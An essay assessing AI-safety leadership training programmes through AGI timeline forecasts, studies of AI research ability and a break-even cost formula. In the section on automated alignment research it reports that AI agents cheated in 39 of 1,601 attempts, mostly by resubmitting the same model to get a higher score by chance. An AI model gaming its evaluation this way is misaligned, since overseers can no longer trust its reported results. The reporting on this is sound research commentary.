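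In October, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) entered the results of a new test of AI research ability into the project's model. The median date for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn called the substitution naive, and it assumes that a trend less than a year old will continue. In February, forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, expected a slower pace. They gave a 25 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people, by 2029 and a 50 per cent chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

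The table counts from December 2026 and treats each of these dates as the end of a leader's usefulness. None of them is actually a forecast of that, since a director may still have to persuade ministers and donors long after AI writes all the software. But the dates give a rough idea of how much depends on the forecast.

| Useful period ends | Years left | Share left after six months' preparation | Share left after three years' preparation |
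|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2028 | 2 | 75% | None |
| Mid-2030 | 3.5 | 86% | 14% |
| Start of 2033 | 6 | 92% | 50% |

If the end comes in late 2028, only people who prepare quickly will lead anything, which is a good argument for fast training over slow. But a quickly trained leader would then have 18 months to work, compared with five and a half years if the end comes in 2033. The programme costs the same in both cases, so it buys about a quarter as much work if the end comes in 2028. A short forecast is therefore also a reason to hire someone who can start next month.

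The remaining years may not be equally valuable. If governments and AI companies make their most important decisions in 2027 and 2028, 18 months of good leadership then could be worth more than five years at a calmer time. Kairos and Constellation seem to have something like this in mind. They accept that short timelines leave less time to learn, but argue that motivated juniors learn fast enough to add urgently needed capacity even if fewer than three years are left.

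They rely on their own experience here, which is more convincing for some jobs than others. A capable graduate can probably learn to run a workshop in three months. Running a 30-person institute is harder to learn, and the reply covers generalists of every kind. Preparation can also last longer than the programme. A Generator resident who started in June 2026 and found a job in August 2027, just within the programme's target, would have taken 14 months, more than half of a two-year period, although the resident's project may have been useful in itself.

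Slow preparation also looks better once we allow for uncertainty about when artificial general intelligence will arrive. Someone who begins a three-year apprenticeship now will finish at the end of 2029, and the Metaculus forecast gives a roughly 70 to 75 per cent chance that it will not have arrived by then. Apprentices also do useful work while they learn, which the table leaves out. A field that prepared only for 2028 could have many people in 2032 who had taken a short course but few who had run anything for long.

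### Research that AI can do

AI may also change what leaders are needed for. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten known faults in small language models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to two days, repeatedly proposing a training method, testing it and checking the score.

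For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents found a better method for each of the seven, after about six hours on average. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Anthropic also makes the model that ran the agents, and two of the three investigators worked there. But agents that began from a human's idea did no better than agents that chose their own, which should worry anyone who expects to spend the next few years directing AI researchers.

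People still decided which faults mattered and which tests would show that a method had worked. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. They warn that the results may not extend to research whose success is hard to measure. Someone also has to watch for cheating, which they found in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

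### Research that AI struggles to judge

AI does much worse at judging which safety research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could pick the better of two research proposals. Experienced safety researchers first scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores were far apart. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for another human researcher.

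Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but they scored close to chance on judgement.

The test is small, and each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points. Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which would mean it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. They think future models could catch up. One reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought the models had too little chance to reason or look things up. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposals would succeed.

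Other studies have mixed results. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong, Xu and colleagues had six models write more than 90,000 proposals using only literature published by the end of 2025, then compared them with papers that human researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only about 18 per cent as well as the papers matched one another. The models found the right general direction much more often than the right concrete approach. An idea that nobody else is pursuing can still be good, but expert reviewers who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the unmatched ones worst. At least four of the six models were lighter and cheaper, so the gap may be smaller for the best systems. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) suggests that AI judges can reproduce people's average scores without reliably telling strong proposals from weak ones.

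In *TasteVal*, by contrast, Jaffe and Sherburn gave models a fixed problem in AI development and let them design a series of experiments, which a separate AI agent carried out. At least two human experts attempted each of the eight problems, and the best attempt at each set the standard. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched that standard with less than half the computing time and at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The researchers had chosen problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, which much of AI safety lacks.

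The speed of improvement is also uncertain. The best models' advantage, measured by computing time, has doubled every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

### What this could mean for leaders

The evidence suggests that AI agents are good at research when someone has chosen the problem and can score the answer, but much less reliable at deciding which problems are worth working on. If this lasts, AI safety will need fewer people to run experiments and more people to set directions and check results. The employers who spoke to MATS Research expected much the same.

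The idea that automating research will increase the need for chief executives is speculative. A laboratory that replaces 30 researchers with agents has fewer people to recruit, supervise and dismiss, and may need a good scientist at the top more than a good manager. But agents could also let three people do what used to take 30, and the field might then have room for many more organisations, each with a founder. Nobody has good evidence about which effect will be larger.

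Kairos and Constellation think it plausible that AI will automate safety research sooner than most other work. They also believe the field already has more good ideas than it has the coordination or political support to put into practice. If they are right, people who can negotiate with a government department or organise a coalition will become more valuable as research becomes cheaper. A minister, for example, may want to question a person who can take responsibility for a recommendation, even if AI wrote the whole report. Kairos and Constellation were recruiting for a programme that trains such people, but their argument does not depend on their experience of running it.

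These points support the case for good leaders more than the case for short courses. AI seems to be making strategic judgement more valuable relative to technical work, but such judgement is among the hardest things to show that anyone has learned in ten weeks. Programmes that mainly supply context and introductions may be more useful to people who already have good judgement from earlier work. If AI learns to judge research as quickly as it learned to design experiments, trainees could lose their advantage before they have spent long in a senior post.

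### A break-even calculation

A simple formula can show how likely a programme must be to produce a leader before it is worth the money. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured most of the quantities in it:

Gain per trainee = *p* × *v* × *f* − *c* − *h* × *D*

- *p* is the chance of producing a leader who would not otherwise exist.
- *v* is the value of that leader to an employer.
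- *f* is the share of useful time left after training.
- *c* is the cost of training one person.
- *h* is the chance of putting a harmful leader in charge.
- *D* is the damage that leader would do.

The average answers in the Rethink Priorities survey of 25 effective altruism leaders give two possible values for *v*. A senior hire adds $455,278 if the employer already has a good second choice, and $1.45 million if the post would otherwise stay empty. For someone who spends six months preparing when two and a half years remain, *f* would be 0.8.

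The $60,000 cost per trainee is a guess, since no full cost seems to be public. The Generator Residency's stipend comes to about $15,000 a person, which would leave $45,000 for housing, travel, project budgets, offices and staff.

If we leave out harm for now, training breaks even when *p* = *c* ÷ (*v* × *f*). With a good second choice available, that is $60,000 ÷ ($455,278 × 0.8), or about 16 per cent. If the post would stay empty, it is about 5 per cent. To break even, a group of 27, the size of the Generator's first cohort, would need to produce four or five additional leaders in the first case and one or two in the second.

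If 2 per cent of trainees become leaders who each do $2 million of damage, the expected cost per trainee rises by $40,000, and the break-even chances rise to about 27 and 9 per cent.

Training also takes senior people's time. Mentoring one trainee for five hours a week over 11 weeks takes 55 hours, and mentoring 27 would take almost 1,500 hours, most of one person's working year. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, 55 hours cost $8,250. But where supervisors are scarce, an hour of their time is worth more than they earn for it. At $500 an hour, the 55 hours would cost $27,500, which is added to the $60,000 in the table.

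The survey averages are probably too high for a typical post, so the last row halves *v*. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Break-even *p* if a good second choice exists | Break-even *p* if the post would stay empty |
|---|---|---|
| Programme cost only | 16% | 5% |
| With the risk of a harmful leader | 27% | 9% |
| With 55 hours of a mentor's time | 35% | 11% |
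| With *v* halved | 70% | 22% |

The difference between the columns matters more than any single guess about cost. A programme can succeed with a modest record if it trains people for jobs that would otherwise have no suitable candidate, but it needs a remarkable record if it only adds a slightly better candidate to a reasonable shortlist. Ten per cent of early MATS alumni co-founded organisations that are still active. Even that rate would fall short of every figure in the middle column, and some of those alumni would have founded something anyway.

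If only two years remain, a resident who needs a year to find a job has an *f* of about 0.4. That doubles every percentage in the table and makes the last figure in the middle column unattainable. The hire is also worth less, because respondents in 2024 may have imagined someone staying for four or five years.

The formula understates the benefit of training because it assigns no value to trainees who do not become leaders. Suppose a quarter of them become first-choice junior hires who would otherwise have left the field, each worth the survey's average of $88,737. That would recover almost $18,000 per trainee and lower the 16 per cent figure to about 12 per cent.

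A programme can also raise *p* by choosing people whose prospects it can change. Take three invented applicants. An experienced founder has a 90 per cent chance of leading an organisation without the programme and 95 per cent with it, so *p* is 5 per cent. A new graduate's chance rises from 1 to 3 per cent, so *p* is 2 per cent. A former charity manager who knows nobody in AI safety might go from 20 to 45 per cent, so *p* is 25 per cent. The manager would benefit most from the place, even though the founder would look best in the programme's list of successful alumni.

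### Recruiting and waiting in the same terms

A training programme pays for every trainee, including those who never lead anything. At $60,000 each and a *p* of 10 per cent, it spends $600,000 for each additional leader. For the same $600,000, an employer recruiting for a $200,000 post could pay a search firm, perhaps $100,000, and double the salary for two and a half years.

That makes recruiting the better choice when suitable people exist and money would persuade them. Offering higher pay does little good if the only suitable people object to the work, or if the organisation would have to raise everyone else's pay too. For the field as a whole, *p* is also lower if the recruit leaves another AI safety organisation, which then has a vacancy.

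Hiring experienced people can also lose time, because the search may take months and a recruit from outside the field needs to learn it, so *f* may be no higher than for a trainee. Teaching the recruit takes some of senior colleagues' time, as mentoring does, though for one person instead of a whole cohort. *h* depends on whether the board would notice if a recruit led the organisation in the wrong direction.

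Waiting is the baseline in the formula, so its gain is zero by definition. It requires no programme budget, but the field loses value every month a post stays empty. Waiting also lets the field learn more about its candidates. Employers told MATS Research that three-month projects are often too short to show who can work independently and who does well only under close supervision. Watching someone for two years should therefore reduce *h*, provided that person has real responsibilities during that time.

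Funders could also wait for better evidence about the programmes. Generator residents are supposed to find jobs by August 2027, about eight months away. If six useful years remain, waiting would take up a ninth of them, which is probably worth it to avoid paying for something that does not work. If two years remain, waiting would take up a third, and a funder might do better to pay for a small second cohort now and decide about a larger one when the results arrive.
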